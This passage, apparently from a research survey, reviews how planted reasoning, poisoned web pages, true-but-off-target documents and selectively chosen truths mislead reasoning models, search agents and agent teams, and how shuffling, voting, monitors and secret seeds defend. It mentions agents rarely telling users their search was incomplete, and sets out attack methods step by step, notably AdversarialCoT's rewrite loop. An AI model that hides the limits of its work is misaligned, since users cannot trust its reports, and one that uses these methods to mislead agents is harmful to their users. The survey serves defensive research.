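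Models that can recognise irrelevant reasoning when asked to check it often still follow it when it appears in their own thinking. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed models with 7 to 70 billion parameters a question and reasoning about a different one, and asked whether the reasoning addressed the first question. Most of the models could tell that it didn't. But when the researchers inserted the same reasoning into a model's own thinking, the model tended to continue it and its accuracy fell sharply. With short irrelevant passages, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

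That disguise gives the attacker an unusual advantage. Someone who controls a web page or a tool's output can add text to a model's input, but that text is usually labelled as outside material. The model may give it less weight than its own earlier reasoning, so these recovery rates may not apply to planted documents.

### When models do recover

The most encouraging results come from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and inserted material such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters or the start of an unrelated line of thought.

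The models continued eight times from each interruption, and a problem counted as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were correct. Most models recovered on nearly all problems, whatever the planted material. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early interruptions did more harm than late ones, as in Li and Goyal's experiment. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent even after five successive wrong steps separated by some of the model's own reasoning.

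QwQ-32B was one of those two, yet it recovered only 53 percent of the time when Li and Goyal interrupted it at the start. Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of this gap. Von Recum and colleagues let a model do at least a tenth of its reasoning before interrupting it, and by then it had probably restated the question. They also planted a single step or paragraph, while Li and Goyal planted a fifth of a whole line of reasoning.

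The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After a planted paragraph about American history, one wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and returned to its problem. In uninterrupted reasoning, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Removing doubt from the reasoning was more harmful than adding errors to it. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far to sound more confident while keeping its content, the share of later sentences expressing doubt fell to about 8 percent. Most models then finished much sooner, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The paraphrase made the models less likely to go back and try another branch, though this isn't an order effect in the usual sense because the steps and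 their order stayed the same.

The researchers also tried to create doubt by adding "Wait" after the planted text. On the logic problems, this raised recovery from an unrelated line of thought by 20.5 percentage points when the interruption came early and by 6.7 points when it came late. It made little difference after a wrong step, where recovery was already high. Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a similar phrase, which helped a lot after incorrect reasoning and only a little after irrelevant reasoning. Even with the phrase, the models did worse than if they had started afresh.

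Models need more reasoning to recover from inserted text. A Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the reasoning at least 53 percent longer in every model and more than seven times as long in the smallest one. An attacker who only wants to exhaust a token budget could therefore succeed even against a model that always recovers. Averaged over the models, the paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 218 to 239 percent wherever it appeared, so its position had little effect on the delay.

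### Training models to recover

Many reasoning models are trained with *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which they attempt problems with known answers and training reinforces the attempts that end correctly. The prompts normally contain no faulty reasoning, so this training does not directly teach a model what to do when some of the reasoning it is given is wrong.

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading reasoning affects four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They chose school maths problems that a model had solved four times out of four. They cut off a correct solution at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters, and had GPT-5 replace the next stretch with plausible but misleading reasoning. The models almost always followed this reasoning to a wrong answer.

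The researchers then trained each model in two roles. As the polluter, it corrupted a stretch of correct reasoning and earned a reward if this led to a wrong answer. As the solver, it continued from the corrupted text and earned a reward for a right answer. At first the solver rarely recovered, so it had few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore showed the model the correct and corrupted versions side by side and had it write a short repair, then trained it to produce that repair from the corrupted version alone.

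| Model | Recovery before training | Recovery after training without repairs | Recovery after training with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 98.7% |

The full training also raised accuracy on clean problems, from 84.9 to 93.7 percent for the largest model. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a related method in which an adversary writes misleading hints and is rewarded more the more they lower the solver's success rate.

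GPT-5 had no part in the main training, so the models had learned more than how to resist corruptions they wrote themselves. But GPT-5 didn't adjust its corruptions to the trained models, and an attacker that did could still beat them. KataGo, for example, learned to beat the original ring attack and then lost to a retrained adversary. The table combines all four cut-off points, so it doesn't show whether early corruption did more harm than late corruption.

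The content of the planted text seems to matter at least as much as its position. The smallest model in the table, which also appears in two of the other studies, recovered from GPT-5's corruptions 12 percent of the time and from Li and Goyal's irrelevant reasoning 61 percent of the time. In one of von Recum and colleagues' tests, with interruptions 30 percent of the way through, it recovered on 65 percent of problems. The comparison is rough because the questions and scoring differed, but a plausible error in work on the right problem is probably harder to recover from than a passage about something else.

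### Newer and larger models

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. Most use open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers need to write into a model's private reasoning, which companies generally don't allow for their commercial models.

Larger and newer models were not consistently better at resisting misleading reasoning. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of planted answers that models followed fell from 59 percent at 7 billion parameters to 6 percent at 14 billion and 1 percent at 32 billion. Yet the newer Qwen3-14B followed 48 percent, and larger models were often worse at recovering from irrelevant reasoning. Models have become much better at finding mistakes when asked to. On five tasks that von Recum and colleagues report, GPT-4 located the first faulty step in 17 to 62 percent of cases, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3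 did so in 64 to 92 percent. But Yang and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can recognise bad reasoning and still continue it.

The newest model tested is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026). Jo asked it one question, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo used a ten-line prompt to tell the model to describe the situation and the task before recommending anything, and it answered correctly all 100 times.

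Jo then put the same instructions inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product. That prompt also included the instruction "lead with specifics". The model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. One response began with "Short answer: Walk" and only afterwards correctly explained the deciding fact, that the car had to be at the car wash.

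Nobody planted these instructions, but someone who could add a harmless-looking style rule to a company's prompt might cause the same failure deliberately. Jo attributes the failure to stating the conclusion first, but the two prompts also differed in length, in the role they gave the model and in many other instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate order. A better test would keep the long prompt and change only whether the recommendation comes first or last. Jo's settings also turned off the model's extended thinking, which would have let it reason before answering.

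## Agents that stop at the first plausible document

Most of the attackers in the previous section had to write directly into a model's prompt or reasoning. Against a *search agent*, a language model that looks up documents before it answers, an attacker may only need to publish a web page. The agent reaches its answer in four steps, and an attacker can interfere with any of them:

1. The agent writes a search query. An attacker can plant clues that lead it to search for the wrong thing.
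2. A *retriever*, such as a web search engine, ranks documents by how well they match the query. An attacker can write a page that matches likely queries, buy an advertising slot or manipulate the ranking itself. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) reports that small, harmless-looking insertions can systematically change how language models rank texts.
3. The agent reads some of the documents, usually from the top. An attacker can make a false document convincing.
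4. The agent searches again or, if an answer seems well supported, stops. An attacker can make a wrong answer look so well supported that the agent stops too soon.

*DRNOISE* (2026) models this process as a loop in which the agent uses everything it has read so far to decide whether to search again and what to search for. Planted documents change the text to which the agent applies its rules for searching, stopping and answering, but not the rules themselves. The first document a search agent reads can change its next query, and therefore which documents it sees, whereas the first car the buyer sees in the car lot has no effect on where the other cars are parked.

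### Bait evidence in knowledge graphs

In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) targeted both the query and the stored information in systems that answer questions from a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts about how things are related. A security analyst might ask such a system how to deal with malware that targets BusyBox, a software package, and launches DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic. The system infers that the malware is probably Mirai and recommends resetting the login credentials.

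These systems represent each question and each possible answer as a point in a space and return the answer closest to the question. Xi and colleagues moved the points in two ways. They added false facts to the graph, and they planted *bait evidence*, misleading details that the user would then include in the question. For example, an attacker could repackage malware so that it shows extra symptoms, which the analyst would add to the question. The bait can be true, because the malware does show those symptoms.

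Xi and colleagues chose the bait by first calculating where the question's point would have to be for the system to return the attacker's answer. They then searched their own partial copy of the graph for chains of facts leading to that answer, and kept the few that best matched that point.

The attack made a medical system give the attacker's chosen treatment as its answer to more than 97 percent of the targeted questions, without affecting its answers to other questions. Xi and colleagues explored two defences, filtering out suspicious facts and training the system on manipulated questions. Both involved a trade-off between resisting attacks and answering ordinary questions well.

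These systems return the top-ranked answer without reading anything, so ranking first has the same effect as being persuasive. In a search agent, a language model reads what the retriever finds and can reject it, so researchers can measure the effects of rank and persuasiveness separately.

### How soon agents stop

Shopping agents can stop searching once they find an acceptable product. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to buy the best product that met a list of requirements. In one set of tasks, the results filled 88 pages. In all 50 runs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

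The researchers also moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results, without changing the request, the catalogue or the products' details. They found that the agents' choices depended on which products they saw early. A seller could exploit this order effect by buying an advertisement.

Early stopping is common in other kinds of search too. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports that a research agent tended to accept the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass.

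Conflicting evidence doesn't reliably make agents search longer. When Shah and Ozgur put a false article at the top of the search results, GPT-5 used its tools an average of 6.6 times per question, compared with 6.5 times without the article. The correct answers could still be found. Human participants with the same search tool answered 93 percent of questions correctly with the false article and 98 percent without it, although the sample was small.

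Users may not know how little an agent has searched. *MExAS* (2026) examines searches meant to be exhaustive. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.1-Sol or GPT-6-Astra, mentioned in 16 of 200 final messages that its search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned this in 72 of 100.

Instructions alone may not make agents stop searching at the right time. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents often judged a search result useless and then failed to act on that judgement. Allowing one model, Qwen3-8B, to answer without evidence made it stop earlier, whatever it had found. All the models did worse when researchers told them exactly when to stop than when software enforced the rule.

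Some newer systems therefore don't leave it to the agent to decide when to stop searching. In *Harness-Search* (2026), a separate auditor tries to write an answer from the evidence collected so far and sends the agent back to search if anything is missing or unsupported. Before each research step begins, the system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) decides what evidence will be enough. Such rules should help against a decoy that supports only part of an answer, but they would help less against one that seems to support all of it.

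### Being ranked first and being believed

Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, but Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested lower ones in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They studied *deep-research agents*, which run many searches on a question and then write a report. They tested two open-source agent programs, each with three language models, on 100 research tasks. For each task, they planted documents supporting a false conclusion and counted the reports that endorsed it.

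Without planted documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. A single planted document raised the rate to 54.7 percent. Zhu and colleagues then varied where the documents appeared in the search results and, separately, when the agent received them:

| Position or time | Reports endorsing the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Front of the search results | 66.2% |
| Spread through the results | 65.5% |
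| Back of the results | 64.5% |
| Before the research began | 40.5% |
| During the research | 44.2% |
| Just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |

Position in the list made almost no difference. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 3 Flash. One type of attack succeeded 77.3 percent of the time with the manipulated pages at the top of the results, 63.6 percent in the middle and 76.7 percent at the bottom, but the differences were not statistically significant.

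The shopping results seem to contradict this, probably because rank mainly determines whether an agent sees a document at all. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' study received ten results per search, so they could see even the last one. An agent that never leaves page 1 won't see a product on page 40. If this is right, an attacker needs to get a document onto the first page but gains little from moving it to first place. Shah and Ozgur used different models, which may still rely too heavily on the top result.

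Timing mattered much more, and late documents did the most harm. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research can contradict or displace a false document that arrives early, but no research follows one that arrives just before the report. Similarly, in Garcia's school maths problems, a wrong answer did far more damage in the last line than at the start. Someone who publishes a web page usually can't choose when an agent will find it, so this weakness is more useful to an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools.

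The style of the planted documents also made a large difference. The false conclusion appeared in 61.0 percent of reports when the documents looked like academic papers and in 37.5 percent when they looked like social media posts. This 23.5-point gap comes from persuasion, and it is much larger than the 1.7-point gap between the front and the back of the results.

The models could recognise these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with search tools, including the three that ran the agents, had all classified as false. But the models failed to use this ability during research. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models continue reasoning that they can identify as irrelevant when asked.

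Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one of the agent programs. Without them, 60–76 percent of its reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. Prompting the agent to treat everything as unverified until it found independent support lowered the range to 37–57 percent. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58 percent. With both defences, the range was 15–62 percent. For the weakest model, the combination worked less well than either defence alone, possibly because the checking agent could find the same planted documents and accept them as evidence.

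Some models resist manipulated pages far better than others. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed what the pages promoted in none of 264 attacks, while Gemini 3 Flash endorsed it in 83.

### A document that imitates the model's reasoning

In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a single document as persuasive as possible to one particular model. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) For each question, the model received the five documents that a retriever ranked highest. The attacker could add one document to the collection but not change the others. The attacker could also question the model and see its reasoning, its answer and the documents it had received.

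The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker asks a few questions and notes how the model organises its reasoning. The models usually announced that they would go through the documents, moved from one piece of evidence to the next, and then summed up.
2. Another language model, Kimi K2, writes a document that follows the same pattern but argues for a wrong answer.
3. The attacker adds the document to the collection and asks the question. If the retriever leaves the document out, Kimi K2 rewrites it to match the question better. If the model reads the document but rejects it, Kimi K2 identifies the evidence that the model relied on and adds an argument against it. This step can run up to three times.

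Song and colleagues tested three reasoning models on 100 questions from each of three collections. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Questions | Version of the document | Reached the top five | Misled the model once there | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | First draft | 73% | 47.9% | 35% |
| MS MARCO | Revised | 90% | 74.4% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | First draft | 91% | 30.8% | 28% |
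| Natural Questions | Revised | 99% | 66.7% | 66% |
| HotpotQA | First draft | 85% | 45.9% | 39% |
| HotpotQA | Revised | 94% | 79.8% | 75% |

The overall success rate is the product of the two columns before it, so the table roughly shows how much each contributed. On MS MARCO, better retrieval alone would have raised overall success from 35 to about 43 percent, and better persuasion alone to about 54 percent. On Natural Questions, nearly all the improvement came from persuasion, because most first drafts had already reached the top five. The study doesn't test whether a document ranked first works better than one ranked fifth.

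Getting a document to the model is also easier than misleading the model with it. A document that stated the wrong answer in one sentence reached the top five 99 percent of the time, but it then misled a small reasoning model in only 24 percent of cases. The best earlier attack succeeded 51 percent of the time on that model. The first draft of AdversarialCoT succeeded 56 percent of the time and the revised version 74 percent, so most of its advantage over that earlier attack came from revising the document in response to the model's answers, a step that was not available to the other attacks.

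Song and colleagues found that a document written for one model usually worked less well on another. The attack also relies on seeing the target's reasoning, so hiding that reasoning would deny the attacker some feedback, though Song and colleagues did not test any defences.

### True answers to a different question

In principle, a good fact-checker could reject all the false documents described so far. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, instead planted pages that correctly answered a slightly different question. One question was how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The correct answer is 123, but the planted pages gave the 2023 figure, 108, and the agent Tongyi Deep Research answered 108.

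To create the pages, the researchers had GPT-5.4 change one detail of each question, such as a date or the relation asked about, so that the answer changed too. A separate check rejected ambiguous questions and unsupported answers. The researchers then made ten pages for each original question. Whenever an agent searched, they combined these pages with the ordinary results, sorted them all by similarity to the query, and showed the agent the top ten. They tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times with the planted pages and three times without.

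Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. The results on XBench, a set of difficult search questions, varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy without planted pages | Accuracy with planted pages | Gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Deep Research | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

A fact-checker that examines each page separately has no reason to reject a true one. The error appears only when someone compares the page with the user's exact question. (Not every planted answer was certainly true. Three people audited 40 of them, and confirmed that all 40 were wrong for the original question but only 34 were right for the altered one.)

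Removing such pages could also lower accuracy. On another benchmark, the planted pages raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 43.0 to 52.3 percent. The answer to one question was Winky, the main character of an old video game. The planted pages named the game, and Gemini used that clue to find the answer, which it had missed without the pages.

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 XBench runs each for Tongyi and Gemini. Excerpts from planted pages appeared in the search results in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs and Gemini in only two. Since both models received the excerpts, the difference was in how they responded to them. The planted pages may also have pushed useful pages off the list, because there were ten of them and the list had ten places.

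The researchers also put a planted page at the top of the results and varied only how late in the search Tongyi saw it. Tongyi gave the planted answer to 9 percent of questions when it saw the page early, 10 percent in the middle and 15 percent late. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding about timing, but a difference of six questions in 100 could easily be chance.

As a defence, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question in mind, to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supported, and to use an answer only if it satisfied the original question. On XBench, this reduced the share of planted answers from 20.7 to 14.3 percent. Accuracy with the planted pages rose only from 52.0 to 53.7 percent, so the model often seems to have replaced the planted answer with another wrong one. In one such error, Tongyi correctly identified a planted number as a molecular weight,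 not the required database number, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number.

### Steering a team of research agents

If agents share their findings, an attacker who controls one of them may be able to influence where the others search. *Good Science with Suppression* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, claims that an attacker can do this using only true statements. The post draws on more than 2,000 experiments in which teams of agents explored the solutions of differential equations. One agent wrote on a shared message board that negative values of a certain setting tended to be unstable, and recommended trying positive values first. According to the post, the other agents stopped exploring negative values within one round, although these also led to valid solutions.

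If the account is accurate, the attack worked almost entirely by changing the search order. The attacker removed no solutions, and the agents could check any solution they found, but they spent their budget searching elsewhere.

The evidence is weak, though. The post doesn't report how often the steering succeeded or how often teams neglected the same region without the message. Its main measurement, a 56 percent drop in certain activity inside a language model, doesn't show what the agents did. The message was also not entirely true, because it warned against a whole range of negative values, while bigsnarfdude says that *some* of them caused difficulties.

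In one replication, an agent happened to run an experiment near the neglected region, got a surprising result and began to explore there. bigsnarfdude recommends requiring a team to check every known branch of the problem before studying any one of them closely. The post reports no test of this rule, and the rule couldn't stop a team from neglecting branches that nobody has listed.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that true statements can mislead a group. They built a set of social media posts around each of 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six news events. One language model selected true reports that made the rumour seem plausible, another split them into posts and chose their order, and a third checked the facts and asked for revisions. For example, some posts placed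 a police officer at the start of the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, and later posts reported his death. An agent concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts didn't establish.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours in more than 65 percent of runs. Agents that read the same selected evidence don't provide independent checks, and combining their judgements helped little. When five agents read the same posts and voted, the majority accepted between 60 and 75 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that saw the posts and all five reports accepted between 58 and 70 percent.

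These agents received a fixed set of posts and couldn't search for more. The study is therefore evidence that selected truths can mislead a group, but not that they can make a research team neglect part of a problem.

Selection also seems to have mattered more than order. In *Lying with Truths*, an earlier paper on the same attack, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the process and measured the effect on the Charlie Hebdo rumours. The full process succeeded 77.0 percent of the time. It succeeded 69.7 percent of the time without the model that split the reports and arranged the posts, and 26.8 percent of the time when one model did everything from a single prompt. Splitting and ordering together therefore added about seven percentage points, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

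The later paper also tests a defence called Grounded Monitor, which uses a language model to judge whether each post would establish the exact claim by itself or merely make it more plausible. The monitor warns the agent if the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it. It gave a warning for 91.1 percent of the manipulated sets of posts and 4.4 percent of ordinary sets about the same events.

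The monitor raised the share of correct decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models. But the test contained 158 rumours and only 80 true claims, and the monitored agents could answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour. An agent that accepted no claims would have scored 66 percent. In a version of the test with invented names, the monitored models scored between 68 and 77 percent, so greater caution may explain much of the improvement. The monitor found direct support in only 39 percent of the sets of posts built around true claims, partly because it doesn't recognise conclusions that follow only from several posts together.

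## Defences that change the search order

Grounded Monitor inspects the evidence, so it suits only reasoners that read posts or documents. More general defences change just the order in which the reasoner examines its inputs, or the rule for when it stops. A theorem prover, a route planner and a shopping agent could all use such defences. But an attacker who learns of the change can move the decoys, as the attacker in the tree example did. The value of a defence like this therefore depends on how much extra work it makes for the attacker and for the reasoner.

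### Shortest candidates first

If every step of a search offers *b* options, there are *b* candidates of length 1, *b*² of length 2, and so on. Breadth-first search down to depth *d* therefore examines

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

candidates, which is never more than twice *b*^*d* when *b* is at least 2. With ten options per step, a search to depth 6 examines about 1.1 million candidates and a search to depth 12 about 1.1 trillion. At a million candidates per second, the first takes about a second and the second about 13 days.

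If a search checks every conclusion at one depth before going deeper, no decoy deeper than the correct conclusion can come before it, however many an attacker plants. The attacker has to use a shorter decoy or lengthen the path to the correct conclusion, for example by padding a genuine proof. Each step of padding multiplies the work of the search by *b*, the number of options per step. Adding useless options also slows the search. Going from ten options per step to 20 makes a search to depth 6 take about 64 times as much work.

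What an attacker can do depends on the setting. In the tournament, someone who writes an opposing program can pad its code. Someone who publishes false web pages usually can't make the true answer longer, but can easily offer a shorter false one.

Grill and colleagues compare uniform planning, which expands every option equally, with planners that expand only the states that might still belong to a nearly optimal plan. If there are *b* options per step and about κ of them might belong to such a plan, a search to depth *d* in problems without chance events takes roughly κ^*d* steps instead of *b*^*d*. With ten options per step, of which two remain, a search to depth 12 needs thousands of steps instead of a trillion. An attacker could respond by making bad options look nearly optimal until late in the search, which raises κ. But κ can't exceed *b*, so the worst case is roughly as many steps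 as breadth-first search, whereas UCT has no such limit.

### Sharing time by program length

Shortest-first search has another problem when the candidates are programs, because a short program may run forever. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a solution, now known as Levin's universal search. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of *l* bits about 1/2^*l* of the total time. Whenever a program prints an answer, a checker tests it, and the search stops at the first answer that passes. If some program of *l* bits produces a correct answer and has it checked within *t* steps, the whole search takes at most a constant times 2^*l* × *t* steps.

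Levin's search gives each program a share of the time that depends only on the program's length, so an attacker can't slow the search down by adding other programs. If a 20-bit program finds the correct answer in 1,000 steps, the search needs about a billion steps. Fair clause selection in theorem provers and Eisenstat's lottery of theorems similarly reserve a share that planted inputs can't use up.

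If the checker would also pass a decoy that a 15-bit program prints in 1,000 steps, the search stops at the decoy after about 33 million steps. This happens whenever 2^*l* × *t*, where *l* is the program's length in bits and *t* is its running time in steps, is smaller for the decoy than for the correct answer. Planting text in the problem helps the attacker because "copy the third line of the input" is a very short program, while the correct answer may need a long calculation. A sound checker rejects the decoy, so the search loses only a little time.

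Few real systems could afford Levin's search anyway. For a 100-bit program, the factor 2^*l* is already about 10^30.

### Random order

Now suppose that one branch of a search holds the correct conclusion and *k* other branches each hold a decoy that would pass the checker. In a random order, each of these *k* + 1 branches is equally likely to come first, so the correct conclusion does so with probability

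1/(*k* + 1).

That is 50 percent with one decoy, 10 percent with nine and 1 percent with 99.

If the search order is random, an attacker needs many decoys instead of one good position. This would hinder a car dealer who had to buy nine bad cars, but hardly someone who can generate nine web pages. A reasoner could make the second attack harder by first picking a publisher at random and then one of that publisher's pages, because the attacker would then need nine publishers.

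An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need more decoys. If one decoy works half the time and one success is enough, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding.

Random order helps less against decoys that only waste time. Suppose each of *k* useless branches takes *T* steps to explore. Each is as likely to come before the correct branch as after it, so the average delay is *kT*/2 steps. The worst fixed order causes a delay of *kT* steps, so shuffling only halves the delay.

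### Random restarts

Solvers that make random choices often finish many runs quickly but take enormously longer on others. Such running times are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very long runs are common enough to dominate the average. In these cases, a *random restart* can greatly shorten the search by abandoning a run after a set time and beginning again with new random choices.

For example, suppose a solver finishes within one second in 30 percent of runs and needs 1,000 seconds in the rest. Without restarts, it takes about 700 seconds on average. If it restarts every second, the average is 3.3 seconds, and fewer than one search in 1,000 lasts longer than 20 seconds. The owner must choose the cut-off carefully, because a solver that restarts every half second might never finish. One well-known schedule, named after the computer scientist Michael Luby, avoids this choice by giving successive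 runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4 units of time, and so on.

An attacker can respond by making lucky runs rarer. If only one run in 1,000 finishes within a second, restarting every second takes about 1,000 seconds on average and gains nothing. Vinyals's pitfall formulas defeat restarts too. Restarts also don't protect against a decoy that passes the checker, because the search ends when it finds one.

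Secret reshuffles work well against an attacker who privately tests harmless edits to a software-verification query until one makes the solver fail. Suppose 30 percent of shuffles make the query fail, and the owner secretly reshuffles it ten times. With a sound checker, the owner needs only one success, and the probability that all ten attempts fail is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

### A secret seed that survives questioning

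A program can't always use fresh random numbers. Its owner may fix the *seed*, the number from which it generates its random choices, so that it always gives the same answer to the same input. Someone who can question the program repeatedly may then be able to work out its search order.

*Faux Determinism* (Ben-David and Ebtehaj, 2026) shows how this happens with a simple task. A program receives a long row of 0s and 1s, at least half of them 1s, and must find the position of a 1. Checking *k* random positions in turn fails with probability at most 1/2^*k*. But if the seed is fixed, the program always checks the same positions, and an attacker can discover them. The attacker submits a row of 1s, sees which position the program returns, changes that position to 0 and submits the row again. After *k* rounds, the attacker knows every position on the list. A row with 0s in only those positions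 makes the program fail, although most of the row is still 1s.

They call an algorithm *faux-deterministic* if it has a secret fixed seed and no efficient attacker can find an input on which it fails. Their solution for this task replaces the list with a branching tree:

1. The program checks a batch of *w* random positions.
2. It moves on to one of two further batches, depending on whether the first contained a 1.
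3. It continues in this way through *d* batches.
4. It returns a 1 from the last batch that contained any.

Nearly every batch contains a 1, so at first the attacker learns only about the final batch on the usual path. If the attacker fills that batch with 0s, they learn about the one before it. If they fill that one with 0s too, the program takes the other branch, to a final batch they have never seen. The attacker therefore has to work through the tree's 2^*d* leaves almost one at a time.

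Ben-David and Ebtehaj prove that when a program checks *d* batches of *w* positions each, an attacker who asks fewer than 2^*d* questions succeeds with a probability of at most *d* × 2^(*d* − *w*). With 20 batches of 50 positions, the program makes 1,000 checks, and an attacker with a million questions has less than one chance in 50 million. If the program used a plain list of 1,000 positions instead, about 1,000 questions would be enough for the attacker to succeed.

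The method extends to any search problem that a randomised algorithm can usually solve and whose answers are easy to check. The proof depends only on how much of the input the algorithm reads and how many questions the attacker asks, so it holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. It also covers attackers with quantum computers.

The checker is essential, as an example from Ben-David and Ebtehaj shows. A program must report whether each of many blocks of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, and its answer counts as correct unless it is wrong about every block. With 20 blocks, random guesses fail about one time in a million. But once a seed fixes the guesses, an attacker can learn them with a single query, a row of 0s, and then change one bit in each block where the guess was "even". Every guess is wrong for the new input, and a program that reads only a small part of each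 block will probably repeat them all because it misses the changed bits.

The guarantee also assumes that most random choices work on every input, which isn't true for solvers facing pitfall formulas. It doesn't help if the seed leaks or the checker accepts decoys. A reasoner that can draw new random numbers for every run doesn't need the tree, because the attacker can't use what it learned from the last run to predict the next.

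### Several orders and a vote

A reasoner can also run several times, each time in a different order, and return the most common conclusion. Suppose that there are two possible answers and that the runs are independent. The vote is then right with these probabilities:

| Chance that each run is right | Vote of 11 runs is right | Vote of 101 runs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
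| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 33% | 12% | under 0.1% |

Voting amplifies whichever conclusion is already more likely, so it works poorly with a search that stops at the first acceptable conclusion. With one decoy in a random order, each run is right half the time, and voting doesn't improve on that. If there are two decoys for the same false conclusion, each run is right a third of the time, and a majority vote over 11 runs lowers the chance of a correct answer from 33 to 12 percent.

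An attacker who expects a vote across runs should make every decoy support the same conclusion. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) consider runs that are each right 30 percent of the time, wrong 60 percent of the time and give no answer 10 percent of the time. They calculate that a vote of 16 runs is right 7.4 percent of the time if all the wrong runs give the same answer, but 88.7 percent of the time if the wrong runs spread evenly over 32 different answers.

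Several recent experiments with language models tested votes over different orders. The closest to an attack is in *Set-LLM*, where Egressy and Stühmer (2025) gave a small model, Gemma 2B, multiple-choice science questions with the options in every possible order. The model, which had trained on similar questions, was right 55.2 percent of the time on average, but would be right only 23.7 percent of the time if an attacker picked the worst order for each question. A vote over all the orders was right 58.9 percent of the time. Since the vote covers every order, an attacker gains nothing by rearranging the options.

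Complete protection requires a run for every possible order of the options. Four options have 24 orders, five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Voting over rotations, in which each option takes a turn in first place, needs only as many runs as there are options. But rotation keeps the options in the same circular sequence, so an attacker who chooses that sequence may still affect the result.

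Combining results from a few orders may be enough to correct ordinary errors. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, had language models pick the most factually reliable of four answers. Combining the scores and rankings from seven orders of the answers raised accuracy on 300 examples from 86.0 to 91.3 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 86.3 to 89.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeated runs on the same order gave no stable gain, so the improvement came from changing the order. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.4, where the method corrected 21 choices and introduced five errors, than for Claude, where it corrected 17 and introduced seven.

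Li and Li found a larger gain on a simpler task, sorting 16 words. They ran the model Qwen3.5-4B 16 times on each list and took a vote among the answers. The vote was right 57.4 percent of the time when every run received the words in the same order, and 78.5 percent of the time when the words were reshuffled before each run. Reshuffling did not make single runs more accurate, but it made the wrong answers coincide less often, so the correct answer was more likely to win the vote.

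The benefit didn't carry over reliably to harder questions. On 768 new questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, shuffling changed the vote's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

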